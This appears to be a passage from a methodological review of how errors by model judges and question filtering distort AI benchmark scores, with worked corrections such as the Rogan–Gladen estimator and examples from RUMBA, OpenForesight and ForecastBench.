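*RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of judges erring in opposite directions. The benchmark tests how well AI systems remember long conversations in Russian, not how well they forecast, and has an English translation of the same 1,543 questions. POLLUX, a model trained to grade Russian text, judged the Russian answers, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the English ones. Both chose from four labels: wrong, incomplete, matching, and right in its main point but with unsupported extra detail. The last two counted as right. A linguist then examined the cases where the judge and human graders chose different labels.

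| | Russian judge | English judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the wrong label | 77 (5.0%) | 96 (6.2%) |
| Of these, right answers counted as wrong | 37 | 11 |
| Of these, wrong answers counted as right | 21 | 36 |
| Net effect on measured accuracy | −1.0 points | +1.6 points |

The English judge made more labelling errors than the Russian judge, but fewer that changed the verdict (47 against 58), because it often labelled wrong answers as incomplete and both labels count as wrong. Together, the two judges' biases would make an equally good system look 2.7 points better in English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.0% in English and 78.6% in Russian. If the same biases applied to its answers, most of that difference came from the grading.

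A judge's instructions also affect which answers pass. "Malia, Sasha and Susan" is wrong under the instructions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, but a judge using the RUMBA labels could classify it as correct in its main point with extra detail. In *Over-Searching*, a judge and a person also disagreed in 16% of cases about whether an answer amounted to declining the question. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge classified the answer as a refusal.

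Judges may also favour their own answers or longer ones. In their exam study, Chandak and colleagues found no sign that the three judges they compared favoured their own answers. Shevtsova and colleagues did not use a GPT model as the English judge because GPT models were among the contestants. Early tests found that judges working without reference answers preferred longer replies. Length is less likely to sway judges in OpenForesight, where answers are usually one to three words long.

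### Correcting the score

A benchmark's headline accuracy is usually the share of answers that the judge accepted. Two numbers are enough to correct it. *Sensitivity* is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The accepted share is then

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{true}) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

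and solving for the true accuracy gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator again, now applied to answers instead of events. If a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a model with an observed accuracy of 40% has a true accuracy of

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.90 - 1}{0.95 + 0.90 - 1} = \frac{0.30}{0.85} = 35\%$$

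Such a judge raises the scores of models that are right less than 67% of the time and slightly lowers the scores of more accurate ones. A model that is right 10% of the time scores 18.5%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 78%. *BLUEX v2* describes leniency as a preferable direction of error for a benchmark that ranks models. If the error rates are the same for every model, the ranking is indeed unchanged, but the gap between any two models' scores shrinks by 15%.

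The ranking can change if the judge's error rates depend on whose answers it is grading. Take a second model that is also right 35% of the time but writes more plausible wrong answers, so the judge accepts 20% of them. Its observed accuracy is

$$0.353 \times 0.95 + 0.647 \times 0.20 = 46\%$$

and it seems to lead by 6 points. Using the first model's error rates to correct its score makes matters worse. The result is 0.365/0.85, or 43%, and the false lead grows to almost 8 points.

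*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows this happening with real exam answers. The denominator of the correction, called $J$ in the paper, is 0.85 in the example. For one judge grading biology questions, $J$ was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's, where the judge did little better than chance. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. In one subject, using the same correction for different models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

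The judge's error rates have to be estimated from a sample of answers that people have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a margin of error that accounts for the limited size of this sample. Suppose the first model's 40% comes from 302 questions, the size of the OpenForesight test set. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the 95% margin around the corrected 35% would be 6.5 points either way. Estimating them from a separate sample of 100 right and 100 wrong answers widens the margin to 8.1 points.

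The human graders' time is better spent on wrong answers, because most of the model's answers are wrong and the judge is less reliable on them. The best split is about 143 wrong answers and 57 right ones, but this only reduces the margin to 7.9 points. A less accurate judge requires a much larger sample. With a specificity of 70%, a sensitivity of 90% and an observed accuracy of 30%, it takes about 200 graded answers to make the whole interval narrower than 10 points, even if the benchmark has unlimited questions.

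Another method starts with the human grades and adjusts them by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full benchmark and on the graded sample. If people accept 35% of a model's answers in the graded sample, and the judge accepts 41% of the same answers but 40% across the full benchmark, the estimate is 35 + (40 − 41) = 34%. The full version, PPI++, gives the judge's figures less weight when the judge is poor, and in the simulations in *Bias and Uncertainty* it remained accurate where the shared correction failed. The method needs human-graded answers from every model in the comparison.

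### Questions that never reach the judge

The judge grades only answers to questions that passed the benchmark's filters. Chandak and colleagues generated 1,000 test questions from articles published between May and August 2025 and kept 302. They first removed the 15% that another AI system, Grok 4.1 Fast, usually couldn't answer even with web search after the event. Because newspapers sometimes report events late, they then looked for when each answer first became known and dropped questions that had resolved too early. Finally, they rejected questions by hand if several answers were possible, the event was still only a plan, the subject was too local, or the answer was already well known.

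Their rule for plans is sensible. If a September article reports that a conference will take place in a certain city in January, they excluded the question because the venue could still change. The search test is riskier because, along with unanswerable questions, it removes answerable ones that are hard for a search agent, such as those with little news coverage. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy on events that are easy to look up afterwards, much like FutureSearch's benchmark.

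Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, cut about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from prediction platforms to 392, mainly to remove items such as "Daily coinflip" and questions about users' private lives. They then tested models on 25 questions in each of six subjects. GPT-5's Brier score averaged about 0.228 across the six and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 0.235, but the comparison depends on the choice of subjects. Claude did better than GPT-5 on geopolitics, and the two would have been roughly level if half of the questions had been on that subject.

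ForecastBench collects only probabilities, so it needs no judge. About half of its questions are about published data series, and a program can look up the outcomes. The rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, so ForecastBench inherits their rulings and annulments.

Its original design scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the current market price. If the price $m$ is the true probability of the event, a forecast $f$ scores $(f-m)^2$ now and has an expected score of $(f-m)^2 + m(1-m)$ once the question resolves. The difference is the same for every forecast, so the ranking is right as long as the price is right.

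Suppose the market price is 80% and the true chance is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% gets a provisional score of 0.04 against the market price, while someone who copies the market gets a perfect 0. After the event, their expected scores are 0.24 and 0.28, so the better forecaster leads on average.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, made the same substitution in training, using the prices of the 512 busiest Polymarket questions as the correct answers. A small model trained this way matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but this doesn't show that it was better at predicting events.

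Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI systems, which it calls bots, and has asked professional forecasters to answer some of the same questions. It does not score annulled questions for either side. The professionals beat the bots in the 2024 and early 2025 rounds.

### People and AI systems on the same questions

Comparisons between people and AI systems are fairest when both answer the same questions and any question dropped for one is dropped for the other. The Metaculus comparison meets this condition, as did ForecastBench's first comparison in 2024, in which superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 of the questions given to AI systems. OpenForesight has no human forecasters.

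Later ForecastBench comparisons are less direct. Kučinskas and colleagues found superforecasters ahead of the best AI systems by 0.017, but the human forecasts came from the 2024 survey, while newer AI systems had answered later questions. The adjustment for difficulty is meant to make the scores comparable. It assumes that a hard question is harder for everyone by the same amount, which would be false if, for example, people are relatively better at geopolitics and one set has more geopolitics questions. AI systems have also improved quickly, so that lead is a poor guide to how people compare with the newest models.

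Dropping questions can distort the comparison even when both sides answered the same questions. If superforecasters had said 90% and the AI systems 80% on a missing 8% of questions, the true lead could be anywhere from 0.002 to 0.018, depending on how those questions resolved.

Question filters can also openly favour one side. Levy notes that an earlier AI system approached the accuracy of the human crowd when its developers tested it only on questions that were easier for the model and harder for people, such as highly uncertain ones. The result applies only to such questions.

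### Are the gaps between models larger than the judging error?

Some gains are too large for judge error to explain. Training on OpenForesight raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by about 25 points, far more than a judge that errs on fewer than 5% of answers could produce.

Smaller gaps in accuracy are doubtful. In one of Chandak and colleagues' experiments, training on 20,000 open-answer questions raised a model's measured accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4%. Even if its true accuracy had not changed, the judge could have produced the whole improvement by accepting wrong answers from the trained model only about 4 percentage points more often. Chance matters too, since the standard error of a 20% accuracy on 207 questions is up to 2.8 points. On the English version of RUMBA, GPT-5.4 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 2.0 points, while the judge was wrong on 3.0% of the answers the linguist reviewed.

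Using several judges can show whether a ranking depends on the choice of judge. In the exam study, rankings stayed highly stable across three judges. But judges that all tend to accept plausible wrong answers would also agree on the ranking.

People could grade every answer on a test set as small as OpenForesight's. At a minute per answer, 302 answers take about five hours, which is less time than building a reliable correction from 200 graded answers for each of several models. A model judge is the only practical choice for training, because Chandak and colleagues' training set has about 52,000 questions and the model answers each one many times.
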